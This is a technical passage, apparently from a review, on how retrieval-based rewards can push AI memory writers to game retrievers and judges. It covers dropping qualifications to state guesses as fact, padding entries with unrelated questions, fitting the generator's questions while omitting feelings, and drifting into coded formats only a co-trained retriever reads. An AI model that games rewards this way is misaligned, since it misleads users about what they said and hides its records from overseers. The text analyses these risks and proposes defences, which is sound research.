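In BM25, each question word that an entry contains contributes its rarity weight multiplied by a factor for how often the entry uses it. With the constant a at 1.2 (most textbooks call it k1), the factor for an entry of average length is

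f × 2.2 / (f + 1.2)

where f is the number of uses. One use gives 1.00, two give 1.38 and three give 1.57, and no amount of repetition can take the factor past 2.2. Shortening the entry helps almost as much. With b at 0.75, another common setting, a single use earns 1.26 in an entry of half the average length and 0.71 in one of twice the average length.

Adding a missing word raises an entry's retrieval score far more than repeating a word it already contains. Suppose that "Andrew" occurs in ten of a bank's 20 entries, which gives it a weight of 0.69, and that no entry contains "dog". Using "Andrew" three times instead of once in the entry about Scout adds 0.57 × 0.69, or about 0.40, to its score for a question about Andrew's dogs. Using "dog" once adds about 2.64, minus a small penalty for the extra length. A writer trained with a keyword retriever therefore gains most by guessing which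 rare words a question will contain.

Some of those words carry no information about the fact. Entries are statements, so "where" and "how many" seldom occur in a memory bank, and BM25 gives them high weights unless the search program ignores common words, as many do. An entry that opens with a complete question would score higher on queries that use the same question words. The advantage shrinks as more entries open with questions, because BM25 lowers a word's weight with each additional entry that contains it, as it does when entries are copied.

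### Which documents embedding search favours

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested how far embedding retrievers look past exact words, as they are supposed to. They took Wikipedia passages with labelled facts, such as that Ubisoft published the game Assassin's Creed Unity, and used a template to turn each fact into a question ("Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?"). They then built pairs of documents that differed in one feature and compared the scores a retriever gave the two, using 250 questions per feature.

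A paired t-statistic, the average difference divided by its standard error, summarizes the 250 differences. Values above about 1.97 or below -1.97 are unlikely to be due to chance. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four main comparisons on six retrievers with 200 pairs each. The table gives its averages. The literal match figure is calculated from the other three and the overall average of 8.72.

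| Feature | Document that scored higher | Document that scored lower | Average size of t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The sentence with the answer, alone | The same sentence followed by the rest of the passage | 15.6 |
| Literal match | The name as the question spells it, such as "Seyhun" | Another form of the name, such as "Houshang Seyhoun" | about 8.9 |
| Early position | The answer sentence at the start | The same sentence at the end | 5.3 |
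| Repetition | The answer sentence and two others that repeat the subject's name | The answer sentence and two others that don't | 5.2 |

Both documents in every row contain the answer, so an ideal retriever would score them about equally. A larger t indicates a more consistent preference, but t also depends on the number of pairs. Dividing t by the square root of that number gives the average score gap in standard deviations. For Dragon+, one of the better retrievers, Fayyaz and colleagues report a t of 16.62 for literal match, which puts the average gap at about one standard deviation of the gaps across questions.

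They attribute the preference for brevity to the way the retriever compresses a whole text into one vector, which unrelated sentences pull away from the question. They cite earlier work in which the preference for the start of a document emerged during a retriever's first stage of training and grew worse with further tuning on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions.

Another comparison removed the answer from one of the two documents. Retrievers trained on labelled questions generally scored the document with the answer higher, though often by a less consistent margin than for brevity or spelling. The original Contriever, trained without labelled questions, tended to score the document without the answer higher.

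### Passing over the evidence

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the features. In each pair, one document had the answer sentence with four unrelated sentences on each side. The other, a foil, gave the subject's name twice and then one sentence about the subject that did not contain the answer. Across eight retrievers, the document with the answer scored higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of the 250 pairs. ColBERT and ReasonIR-8B, which use more computation than the others, did best.

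When the foil also contained a sentence with a false answer, five of six retrievers ranked it above the evidence document every time, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of pairs. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly when given the evidence document, but did worse with the poisoned foil than with no document at all.

The test exaggerates the danger for a memory bank. A typical entry is a sentence or two, whereas the evidence in this test sat in the middle of a passage about something else. The result applies better to systems that store long pieces of raw dialogue. The researchers also examined 60 ordinary retrieval failures by hand. Of these, 33 involved a long document, 11 a literal mismatch, six repetition and two position, with some failures in more than one group. In a bank of short entries, the choice of words and names probably matters more than position.

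Most of these preferences also favor what people would call good writing, because a short entry that opens with the subject's name and uses familiar words is easier to read. However, a writer may remove useful information to make an entry short.

### Rewriting the question first

An entry that copies the expected question might lose its advantage when a query rewriter changes the question before the search. Goyal and colleagues tested five ways of rewriting the question. The simplest has a model rephrase it. HyDE has a model write a passage that might answer the question, then searches with that passage. Query2Doc adds the generated passage to the question. The last two methods were HyDE and Query2Doc using a model first trained on the source document.

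Rephrasing looked best, cutting the average t from 8.72 to 4.02 and the number of significant biases from 21 to 13, out of 24 combinations of retriever and feature. But it hardly helped with the foils. On three retrievers, the evidence won in 0.0%, 0.8% and 2.0% of pairs with the original question, and in 0.0%, 0.8% and 3.6% after rephrasing.

Part of the explanation is that t divides the average difference by a measure of its spread, so noisier scores lower t even if the underlying preference remains. Goyal and colleagues checked this by correlating the scores with each feature. After rephrasing, the correlation more than doubled for repetition and more than quadrupled for position. Every method made the retrievers more sensitive to repetition, perhaps because language models tend to repeat a question's terms when they write a passage about it.

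HyDE got the best result with the foils, 26%, using the specially trained model and a retriever called CoCoDR. The same method reached 2.8% and 5.2% on the other two retrievers. The 26% is hard to interpret because the model had been trained on the passage containing the answer and could have written the answer into its search text. An assistant's query rewriter would need similar training on each user's conversations.

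Rewriting also protects only temporarily if the rewriter stays the same throughout the writer's training, because the writer would then earn its reward by matching the rewriter's phrasing, which is probably more regular than a user's. This follows from how the training works, but Goyal and colleagues could not test it because they had no writer.

### The preference for machine-written text

A memory bank may hold the user's own words alongside notes written by a language model, and several studies have found that embedding retrievers rank machine-written text higher. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) investigated where this preference comes from. They mixed human passages with versions that Llama 2 had rewritten without changing the meaning, then measured how often each kind ranked first for the right question.

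On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, Contriever scored 27.7 on human text and 22.7 on machine text before supervised training, and 24.0 on human text and 31.0 on machine text after tuning on MS MARCO. Training on a set of Wikipedia questions gave a larger contrast. Contriever scored 41.7 on human text and 14.6 on machine text after training on the human passages, and 22.1 and 36.7 after training on their rewritten versions.

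Xion and Nejdl conclude that the preference for machine text comes from training and that MS MARCO consistently produces it. Their tables support the first claim better than the second. After MS MARCO training, one of their four retrievers still slightly favoured human text on the Wikipedia questions, by 9.6 to 8.9. On SciFact, the same training narrowed the E5 retriever's existing lead for machine text from 15 points to 4.4.

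The cause is in dispute. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, argue that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents with varying amounts of randomness. The less random versions had lower perplexity and scored higher, with correlations stronger than −0.8 on three datasets. In an analysis meant to isolate the causal effect, lower perplexity significantly raised the score in ten of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retriever's own network. The lower-perplexity passage got the higher score only about half the time (42.2% of pairs for Contriever on SciFact), so perplexity did not predict which passage scored higher.

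If the perplexity account is right, a writer trained on retrieval would drift towards smooth, generic phrasing, and a user's odd but exact words, such as a nickname or an unusual job title, would be at a disadvantage. On Xion and Nejdl's account, the direction of the drift would instead depend on the retriever's training data, and a developer would have to test that retriever to predict it.

### A cautious entry and a confident one

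An invented case shows how a preference for certain wording can cost a memory its accuracy. A man tells his assistant that his sister Maya may have moved to York in June, but he isn't sure. Later the system receives the question "Where does Maya live now?" One writer stores

"Maya may have moved to York in June, according to her brother, but it's unconfirmed."

Another stores

"Maya lives in York now."

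The first entry accurately reflects the conversation, but the second misrepresents it, even if Maya did move, because the conversation supports only the possibility of a move.

Suppose the bank has 20 entries averaging ten words each. "Maya" occurs in ten of them, "live" in two and "now" in three, so their weights are 0.69, 2.13 and 1.79. The search program ignores "where" and "does" and treats "lives" as "live". With the same constants as before, the cautious entry has 15 words and matches only "Maya", so it scores 0.83 × 0.69 = 0.58. The confident entry has five words and matches all three terms, so it scores 1.26 × 4.61 = 5.8, ten times as much.

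The cautious entry scores 0.58, below the 0.69 of an average-length entry that mentions Maya once. Nine other entries mention her, so the cautious one will probably miss the top five. Its score is low partly because its qualifications add length but contain no words from the question. Cutting the entry to "Maya may have moved to York" would raise its score to 0.83. An embedding retriever would probably also favour the confident version, which is shorter and closer to the question's wording, although Fayyaz and colleagues did not test hedged statements.

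The judge adds a second incentive. Given the confident entry, the reader answers "York". Given the cautious one, it answers that Maya may have moved to York, which an exact-match rule marks wrong and a more lenient judge may accept. Let s be the share of such cases in which the reference answer is the confident one, and suppose that in the rest the reference answer is that the matter is unconfirmed. Suppose also that the confident entry reaches the reader 95% of the time and the cautious one 40%, that the judge accepts a hedged answer 70% of the time when the reference is confident, and that the reader fails without the entry. The expected rewards are

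confident: 0.95 × s

cautious: 0.40 × (0.7 × s + 1 − s) = 0.40 × (1 − 0.3 × s)

The confident entry earns more whenever s is above 0.37. At s = 0.6, it earns 0.57 and the cautious entry earns 0.33. Training would then make the writer more likely to leave out qualifications, although the guess is wrong four times in ten.

If both entries reached the reader 95% of the time, the cautious one would earn 0.78 at s = 0.6, much more than the confident one, and the break-even point would rise to 0.77. So most of the incentive to overstate in this example comes from retrieval, and a developer can remove that part without changing the judge.

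### Predicted questions and cues

Search engines have long added words to documents to make them easier to find. In *Document Expansion by Query Prediction*, Nogueira, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a model on pairs of questions and relevant documents to predict which questions a new document could answer. Their system, doc2query, appends the predicted questions to the document before indexing it. With a second model reordering the results, it got the best scores at the time on two retrieval tasks.

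For Maya, expansion could produce the entry "Where Maya lives now: Maya may have moved to York in June, according to her brother, but it's unconfirmed." This entry has 19 words and uses "Maya" twice. Its BM25 score is 3.6, against 0.58 for the cautious entry without the opening phrase. The confident entry still scores higher, at 5.8, but the expanded entry beats every entry that matches only Maya's name. A writer can therefore keep the qualification and still get most of the gain from matching the question.

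Expansion can go wrong even when no reward encourages gaming. *Doc2Query--* (Gospodinov, MacAvaney and Macdonald, 2023) reports that the model sometimes predicts questions about content that the document does not contain. Using a separate relevance model to discard poor predictions before indexing improved retrieval by up to 16% and made the index 33% smaller.

Memory systems use shorter cues. Suhail, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PSD*, describe MEMORA, a memory system in which each entry has a brief heading and a separate value that holds the information. A language model also writes several cue anchors for each entry, each made of a main entity and a key aspect. Maya's entry might have the cue "Maya + current home". One cue can lead to several entries. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes a related design in which tags link cues to memory contents, so the agent can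 recall a memory in steps.

Suhail and colleagues trained small models to write these entries and cues by imitating GPT-4.1-mini. Because this training does not reward retrieval, it gives the models no incentive to write cues that overstate what their entries contain. The models can still pick up whatever habits GPT-4.1-mini has.

A developer can also train a writer on examples that take the question into account. In *Grounding Memory Summarization in Utility Intent*, Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write entries after seeing a question and its answer, then trained a student model to produce the same entries from the conversation alone. The method mainly teaches the student which facts to keep, but the student also learns to write short entries packed with facts, as the teacher does.

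That terse style did not make the entries easy to find. With a standard embedding model and a Llama writer, the entry that held the evidence ranked first for only 25.8% of validation questions and reached the top ten for 64.4%. Lei and colleagues blame the style, since embedding models learn mostly from ordinary prose. The apparent conflict with the preference for brevity may arise because Fayyaz and colleagues removed sentences unrelated to the question, while a terse summary may also lose words that a question would repeat. Lei and colleagues did not compare terse and wordy entries under the same retriever, so their figures can't show whether the terse style hurt retrieval.

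They responded by adapting the retriever to the entries. A writer rewarded for retrieval success could close the same gap by changing its wording, and a gap this large gives it a strong incentive to do so.

### What the wording may change

A reviewer can separate useful wording from gaming by comparing the entry with the conversation and checking whether the new wording changes what the entry asserts, drops a qualification such as a date, a source or a doubt, or claims relevance to questions the entry can't answer.

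| Entry | Changes the claim | Drops a qualification | Claims false relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where Maya lives now: Maya may have moved to York in June, according to her brother, but it's unconfirmed." | No | No | No |
| "Maya may have moved to York." | No | Yes, the date and the source | No |
| "Maya lives in York now." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Where does Maya work? Who are Maya's friends? Maya may have moved to York in June, according to her brother, but it's unconfirmed." | No | No | Yes |

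Only the first entry meets all the criteria. The second is debatable, because every memory leaves something out and the date may never matter. Dropping sources and dates from most entries is more serious, because a later correction will then have nothing to refer to.

The fourth entry contains only true statements, so it would pass a truth check. It does harm by taking a place in the top five when somebody asks about Maya's job. Whether a writer would learn to produce it depends on the reward. The entry usually lowers a reward for correct answers, but if the reward depends on how often the retriever returns a type of memory, as in *CMI-Mem*, every such appearance raises it.

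A developer can automate part of this comparison. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) trains a memory writer with a reward for correct answers plus a score from a verifier that judges whether each change to the memory is semantically safe. Such a verifier could penalize the writer for turning "may have moved" into "lives" when the change occurs, even if no question ever tests it. The fourth entry would need a different check, similar to the relevance filter that Gospodinov and colleagues used on predicted questions.

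The verifier is also a language model, so the writer could learn phrasings that it accepts too easily. The verifier's penalty for overstating has to exceed the reward gained by overstating. In Maya's case, the confident entry earned 0.24 more than the cautious one at s = 0.6, so a penalty below 0.24 would leave the confident entry ahead.

### Keeping index text apart from the content

The most direct countermeasure is to give each entry two fields. The retriever searches the index text, which holds the cues and predicted questions, and the reader receives only the content. The writer can then make the index text resemble a question as closely as possible without changing what the reader learns about Maya. If the index text retrieves both versions of the entry equally often, the confident version is worth writing only when the guess is right more than 77% of the time, instead of 37%.

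Putting the index text in a separate field does not remove the judge's preference for a definite answer, and it reduces the penalty for listing questions that the entry does not answer. In a shared field, a long list of irrelevant questions takes up the reader's context and may confuse it, but the reader never sees a list in a separate field. Capping the number of cues limits the damage, as does filtering out cues that the content does not address. The index text can also go out of date. If the writer corrects an entry but not its cues, the retriever will keep finding the entry for questions that it no longer answers.

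### Reranking on the content

With reranking, the retriever first collects perhaps 50 candidates, then a slower model scores each one against the question, using only the content field. Nogueira and colleagues combined their expanded documents with a reranker. This combination suits memory well because index text can get an entry into the candidate list, but the entry keeps a high rank only if its content is relevant.

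The second stage can only reorder what the first stage found. If 50 entries with misleading cues fill the candidate list, the cautious entry never reaches the reranker. The reranker may be biased too. ColBERT compares a question with a document word by word, and ReasonIR-8B is much larger than most retrievers, yet they ranked the evidence above the foil in only 7.6% and 8.0% of pairs. Rerankers usually read the question and the document together, which neither model does, so these results only suggest that extra computation is not enough. Developers should also check that the reranker scores relevance and not confidence, or it will again favor "Maya lives in York now".

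### Lowering entries that turn up too often

An entry that claims false relevance will appear for many questions and help with few of them. Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, built a layer called AMIE that lowers the rank of such entries and leaves their text alone. A language model sees each question with the memories that the host system retrieved for it, and marks each memory to keep or suppress. If n is the number of times it has marked a memory for suppression, the memory's later scores become

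new score = old score × (1 − λ × n / (n + κ))

where λ sets the maximum penalty and κ sets how quickly the penalty grows. With λ = 0.5 and κ = 5, both invented, five marks lower the score by 25%, and no number of marks can lower it by more than 50%.

AMIE improved results in all 15 combinations of five memory systems and three benchmarks, by 0.70 to 3.37 points. A cruder version that penalized every retrieved memory, useful or not, did surprisingly well on LoCoMo. But it lowered accuracy for three of the five systems on GroupMem, a test of group conversations, because useful facts that answer many questions are also retrieved often. A frequency penalty can't distinguish these facts from badly worded memories without judging relevance.

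Hu and colleagues did not train a writer against this layer. A writer trained that way could exploit the formula, because AMIE attaches its count to a memory's identity and starts each new memory at zero. Deleting an entry and storing the same text as a new one would clear the penalty. The developer could prevent this by passing the old count on to any entry that closely resembles a deleted one.

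### Training the retriever against the biases

The work on machine-written text shows that training can reverse a retriever's preferences, so training should also be able to weaken preferences for brevity, spelling, position and repetition. A developer could take the pairs built by Fayyaz and colleagues and train the retriever to score the evidence above the foil. For memory, each pair would need a cautious entry and an overconfident one, and the training would need to keep the retriever from preferring the overconfident entry. Goyal and colleagues think that fixing position bias in particular will require changing the retriever, because the bias is already in the document's vector before any question arrives.

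Ordinary supervised training on MS MARCO doubled Contriever's score on a standard retrieval test, from 0.25 to 0.50, but raised its success against the foils only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

Correcting the scores afterwards takes less compute than retraining. Wang and colleagues propose estimating the effect of perplexity from a small sample and removing it from each new score. This method can only correct for a known cause, and Xion and Nejdl's experiments leave doubt about whether perplexity is the right one.

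Training a retriever this way also corrects only the biases on its list. The writer tries many wordings during training, so it may find a bias that nobody tested for. Repeating the correction on the writer's latest entries would help, but a retriever that keeps learning from the writer can start to depend on the writer's habits.

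## Storing only what the training questions ask

A well-worded memory helps only if it contains the fact needed to answer a later question. The writer learns which facts to keep by training on a finite set of questions, usually generated by another language model, and the reward measures success only on those questions.

In the running example, suppose that 30 of the 40 durable facts are names, places, dates and purchases, and the other ten are feelings and tastes, such as a user's dread of her job. Suppose the question generator never produces questions about feelings or tastes. A writer that stores only the 30 plain facts can then answer every question. With the same crowding as before, the retriever finds each entry about 94.2% of the time, so the expected reward is 0.942. A writer that stores all 40 facts scores lower, at 0.933, because its ten extra entries answer no question and slightly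 crowd the rest.

That difference is small enough to be lost in training noise, but any storage penalty widens it, and nothing in the reward favours the complete bank. The writer may also memorise which facts the questions tested in particular training sessions. Testing on new sessions will reveal this memorisation, but if the same generator writes the new questions, it won't reveal that the writer has learned which kinds of fact the generator tends to produce questions about.

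### How MemBuilder generates its questions

Shen and colleagues prepare all of MemBuilder's training questions before reinforcement learning begins. For each session, a program retrieves the 20 most similar memories from a bank of earlier sessions. Claude 4.5 Opus reads the session and these memories, then writes five questions with reference answers. Fifty conversations yield about 2,400 sessions and 12,000 questions. The memory-writing model attempts each session eight times in each of five passes through the data, so all 40 attempts are scored on the same five questions.

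Under the prompt for Opus, half of the questions should concern the current session alone, 30% should combine several sessions, and 20% should involve dates or the order of events. Each question must use the first person, ask about a fact rather than an opinion, have one clear answer, and mention a specific name, date, place or product that helps the retriever. The prompt gives "What city did I visit last month?" as a good example and "How do I feel about my job?" as a bad one.

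These rules make grading easier, but a writer that omits the user's dread of her job loses no reward. The rules also don't guarantee any questions about facts that have changed. The output format has a label for such questions, but the three target shares already add up to 100% without them. Every question must also be answerable from memory, so unlike Hy-Memory's trap questions, none trains the writer to leave something out.

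The retrieved memories also limit which questions Opus can write, because it cannot connect the current session to a remark that the earlier bank omitted.

MemBuilder has one partial safeguard, a length penalty that also applies when the writer stores less than half as many tokens as an expert model did, unless the difference is under 200 tokens. This discourages the writer from dropping most of a session, but the writer can still meet the minimum by adding detail to the facts that Opus tends to ask about.

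### More questions of the same kinds

Asking questions after every session makes it easier to tell how much each memory edit contributed to the reward. Shen and colleagues tested this by withholding the question reward from a random share of sessions. Accuracy on LoCoMo fell steadily as the rewards became rarer, from 84.23% with rewards for every session to 80.92% with rewards for one session in eight. A memory writer trained only to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 81.74%.

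However, rewarding one session in eight also cuts the number of questions from 12,000 to about 1,500. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of quicker feedback from that of a wider range of questions.

More questions from the same prompt would cover more dates and purchases but still no feelings. *CMI-Mem* makes the same objection to MemBuilder's dense rewards. Three graduate students checked 100 of MemBuilder's questions and judged 92% of the reference answers correct, with most of the errors in date arithmetic. They judged only the questions they saw, so the check did not measure which facts the questions missed.

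MemBuilder's results are the best evidence against severe overfitting. Its writer trained only on LongMemEval conversations. Reinforcement learning after the imitation stage raised accuracy by 1.5 points on LongMemEval (from 84.25% to 85.75%), 2.5 points on LoCoMo, and 1.5 points on PerLTQA, a benchmark about the lives of fictional characters. A writer that had fitted its training questions too closely should have gained less on LoCoMo and PerLTQA than on LongMemEval. But neither of those two benchmarks has a category for preferences or feelings, so a weakness in those areas could go unnoticed.

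### Question rewards and information rewards

*CMI-Mem* directly tries to make the writer less dependent on questions. It trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on MemBuilder's training conversations, with new questions that DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated by the same method. It adds the reward for new information, which needs no question, and compares different rewards on 400 held-out LongMemEval questions.

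| Reward used in training | All 400 questions | 27 preference questions | 114 questions about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 53.25% | 70.37% | 28.95% |
| Questions only | 56.50% | 59.26% | 35.96% |
| New information only | 45.00% | 59.26% | 27.19% |
| Both | 67.00% | 70.37% | 55.26% |
| Both, in the full system | 68.50% | 85.19% | 55.26% |

The full system also links each entry to the dialogue it came from, so the reader sees the original words. The group sizes in the table are calculated from the percentages.

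Training on questions alone raised the score by 3.25 points, or 13 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. If the writer had closely fitted the generator's questions, it should have done well on new questions from the same benchmark, so the overall result looks more like weak learning than overfitting.

The results by question type give some support to overfitting. With the question reward alone, the writer answered eight more questions about time correctly than the untrained model, and five more about changed facts. It answered three fewer about preferences, and MemBuilder's rules against asking for opinions would tend to exclude such questions. When the researchers added the question reward to the version with linked entries, correct preference answers fell from 17 to 11. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but 27 questions are too few to establish that it occurred, and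 the information reward alone also lowered the preference score.

The information reward helped the writer as a supplement to questions but hurt it when used alone. Raising the reward's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 cut the overall score to 63.00%, and raising it to 0.7 cut the score to 59.50%.

Two examples show this kind of omission. One user bought a laptop backpack on 15 January and received it on 20 January. The writer trained on questions alone stored only the arrival, so the system could not work out how long delivery took. Another user asked for tips on keeping a kitchen clean. The same writer's profile of this user had a single line about their work in education. The writer trained with both rewards had recorded food preferences and cooking interests, which the assistant used in its advice. As in the other case studies, unequal training time may explain part of the difference.

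### Tasks that differ from training

Tasks unlike the training questions are a better test of overfitting. MemoryAgentBench has four groups of such tasks: recalling facts, learning from examples in the conversation, understanding long texts, and replacing old facts with new ones. The overall score is the average of the four. In the table, "combined reward" means the full *CMI-Mem* system, and plain retrieval passes the ten most similar pieces of raw text to the reader.

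| System | Recall | Learning | Understanding | Replacing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 49.3 | 7.5 | 44.0 | 22.0 | 30.7 |
| Memory-R1, 4B | 64.4 | 37.2 | 39.7 | 28.0 | 42.3 |
| MemBuilder, 4B | 66.3 | 9.8 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| Combined reward, 4B | 70.5 | 48.2 | 35.0 | 31.0 | 46.2 |
| MemBuilder, 8B | 67.0 | 42.2 | 35.7 | 62.0 | 51.7 |
| Combined reward, 8B | 71.4 | 51.0 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 56.7 |

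At 4 billion parameters, the combined reward leads MemBuilder by 11.1 points overall. One set of tasks, in which the system must learn to label new items from labelled examples, accounts for 9.9 of those points. The system scored 83.6 on this set with the combined reward, against MemBuilder's 4.2, and the set makes up an eighth of the overall score.

The linked entries could explain that result without the reward, because they let the reader see the exact labelled examples. When the researchers had the large model Qwen3.7-Max write memory without any training, their design scored 87.0 on this set and MemBuilder's scored 43.6. The 8B model's lead is only 5.0 points, but it is more convincing because it extends across all four groups. The labelling tasks contribute 2.2 points of it.

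The MemBuilder baseline was also weaker than the published system because the researchers retrained it without the imitation stage. In Shen and colleagues' tests, dropping that stage lowered the LongMemEval score from 85.75% to 62.75%. The retrained version also trailed the model trained with the combined reward on the familiar benchmark, scoring 56.5% against 67.0%. It did comparatively badly on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, whereas an overfitted writer would do well on the familiar ones.

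Plain retrieval beat every trained writer at understanding long texts, mainly because it answered 71.8% of questions about detective stories correctly, while the trained writers answered between 49.3% and 65.5%. A decisive clue may look trivial on first reading, and a writer that has learned to keep names and dates could easily drop it. But untrained models writing notes scored 46.5% to 66.2% on these questions, so at least part of the loss comes from replacing the text with notes.

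Testing three models on MemoryAgentBench with the same memory design could distinguish between these explanations: the untrained 4B model, the writer trained only on questions, and the writer trained on both rewards. The published comparison of rewards uses only LongMemEval, which also supplied the training conversations.

### Rewards that look for the answer's words

Some training programs check whether the memory contains the words of the reference answer. *Look Back to Reason Forward* uses this check to train ReMemR1, an agent that reads a long document in chunks and can search its own earlier notes. After each chunk, the agent receives a reward equal to the increase in recall, the share of the answer's words that appear in its memory. It receives a similar bonus when a search of its earlier notes finds answer words missing from both its current memory and the current chunk.

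This reward can give more credit for an irrelevant note than for the answer, as MemAgent's question about the director of "Big Stone Gap" shows. Suppose the reference answer is "Greenwich Village, New York City". The first chunk mentions an unrelated music team based in New York City. If the agent writes that down, its memory contains three of the five answer words and it earns 0.6. When it later finds the director's home in Greenwich Village, it earns only the remaining 0.4.

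This reward helps by giving the agent feedback long before its final answer. ReMemR1 usually beat MemAgent in its own paper. With 6,400 documents in the context, its 7-billion-parameter version answered 80.8% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 75.8% for MemAgent. ReMemR1's ability to search old notes may explain some of the lead.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, criticise the word check because it can reward overlapping words without evidence for the answer. When they retrained ReMemR1 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 6.2% on LongMemEval, compared with 10.0% for a model trained only on final answers. They suggest the word check as "one possible explanation" for the lower score. Their run used 512 training examples and a much smaller model than the original, so it is weak evidence about the reward itself.

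Their alternative measures how much the memory raises the model's probability of the reference answer. For an answer y of |y| tokens, a question x and a memory M, the gain is

gain = [ log P(y | x, M) − log P(y | x, no memory) ] / |y|

If a one-token answer has probability 0.05 without the memory and 0.60 with it, the gain is ln(12), or about 2.5. The training program adds this gain only for attempts that also answer correctly. The resulting model scored 12.8% on LongMemEval.

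Another experiment rewarded the memory for making the question, not the answer, easier to predict. The share of attempts whose final memory repeated the question rose quickly during training, but stayed close to zero under the original reward. The LongMemEval score fell from 12.8% to 8.0%. This is a measured case of a model gaming a memory reward, but the agent could see the question while it read, whereas a model writing memories for later sessions would have to guess the question first.

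Measuring support for the answer avoids the simplest word tricks, but it ties the reward more closely to the training questions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way could omit important qualifications. The model would still get no reward for storing a fact that no question needs.

Checking for the answer's words causes similar trouble in evaluation. MemoryAgentBench's official method for most tasks accepts an output if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. *CMI-Mem* points out that a longer output is more likely to contain the right words by accident. An answer that gives both the old and the corrected value also passes, so a system asked how many stars a user needs for the Gold level could reply "125 or 120". *CMI-Mem* instead uses a language model as the judge for most tasks, but the judge's instructions tell it to be generous and accept an answer that "touches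 on the same topic" as the reference.

### What a different training set changes

If the training questions shape what a model learns, changing them should change its strengths. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the reader. The researchers built the memory bank with fixed rules and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer from it. They trained one version on 152 LoCoMo questions, another on 60 LongMemEval questions, and a third on all 212.

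On LongMemEval, training on the mixed set gave the best F1, 0.155, compared with 0.141 for the untrained model. The mixed version improved from 0.124 to 0.147 on questions about changed facts, while the version trained on LongMemEval alone did best on questions about time. All three trained versions scored below the untrained model on the 20 preference questions. He and colleagues conclude that the training mix affects particular skills more than the average score, but caution that individual gains may not be statistically reliable.

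Their LoCoMo results are harder to trust. They report that the mixed set scored highest there too, at 0.131. But weighting their per-type scores by question count gives 0.120 for the mixed set and 0.131 for LoCoMo alone, which reverses the order. The LongMemEval figures pass the same check.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence about memory writers. It suggests that a small set of questions can favour some kinds of answer, but He and colleagues leave open whether the same happens when a model learns what to store.

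### Fresh questions and held-out types

MemBuilder and *CMI-Mem* both generate their questions once, before training. Generating a new set for each training pass would test more facts. Suppose a session contains 12 facts that the questions could cover, and each set of five questions tests five of them at random. A fixed set leaves seven facts untested throughout training. With a new set for each of five passes, the chance that a given fact is never tested is (7/12)⁵, or about 7%.

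This would be affordable for MemBuilder. Generating its 12,000 questions cost $70, so four more sets would add about $280, compared with $581 per training run for the models that answer and judge the questions. In practice the gain would be smaller than calculated, because a generator tends to return to the most obvious facts. Developers could show it the earlier questions and tell it to avoid them, but fresh questions would still miss any kind of fact that the prompt excludes.

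Developers can detect that gap by keeping some question types out of training and using them only for evaluation. In the running example, the writer that stored only plain facts scored 0.942 in training, slightly more than the writer that stored everything. If a quarter of the test questions asked about feelings and tastes, its expected score would drop to 0.75 × 0.942, or 0.71. The writer that stored everything would still score 0.93.

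The comparison should also include the untrained model, because some question types are harder than others. If scores rise on the trained types and fall on the held-out ones, that would suggest the writer is fitting the training questions. The held-out questions should come from a different prompt, and preferably a different author, so that they do not share the generator's patterns. They also stop being a useful test if developers keep adjusting the reward until those scores improve.

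### Writers that question themselves

A writer could also test its own memory after a session by writing questions about the conversation, trying to answer them from the memory bank and repairing any gaps. It could do this after deployment too, when no prepared questions exist.

The training questions must come from the original conversation, because questions generated from the memory entries can't cover facts that the model failed to store. Even then, a model that omits a remark from memory as too minor may omit it from the questions for the same reason.

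Suppose a writer stores 32 of 40 durable facts and omits eight. An independent questioner that asks about half of the facts would ask 16 questions about stored facts and four about omitted ones. The bank would pass 80% of them, which matches its true coverage. If the writer instead asks the questions itself, and asks about half of the stored facts but only one in ten of the omitted ones, it would ask an average of 0.8 questions about omitted facts, and the bank would pass about 95%.

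Using another model to write the questions helps only if it selects different information as important than the memory writer does. MemBuilder's writer first learned by imitating Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and was then rewarded based on whether a separate reader could use its memory to answer questions written by Claude 4.5 Opus. Two models from one company may well miss the same things, though Shen and colleagues did not test for this.

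Rewarding the memory writer for passing questions it generated itself would make the problem worse, because it could get more reward by asking easy ones. Using a frozen model to write the questions removes that incentive, but not any gaps in what that model asks about. To find those gaps, developers can ask people to list the durable facts in a sample of conversations, then count how many the generated questions don't cover.

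## Adapting to a retriever or reader trained alongside the writer

The training questions stay fixed while the writer learns, but a developer may also train the retriever or the reader, and the writer and that component can then adapt to each other. No paper on the memory systems discussed below reports a private format that only such a pair can use, so this possibility remains an inference from how the rewards work. Some of the papers do include enough numbers to look for signs of one.

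### How a pair drifts

Suppose a writer and an embedding retriever both learn from the reader's answers. After a correct answer, training moves the question's vector closer to the vectors of the entries that helped.

The writer usually stores "Andrew has adopted two dogs, Buddy and Scout", but in a few attempts it stores "ANDREW>pets>dog=2". Some of these coded entries reach the top five by luck and the reader interprets them correctly, so training makes the code more common. The retriever's successes then include more coded entries, and it learns to rank the code highly whatever fact it carries. In the next round, a coded entry outranks a plain one that states the same fact, so the writer earns even more reward for using the code.

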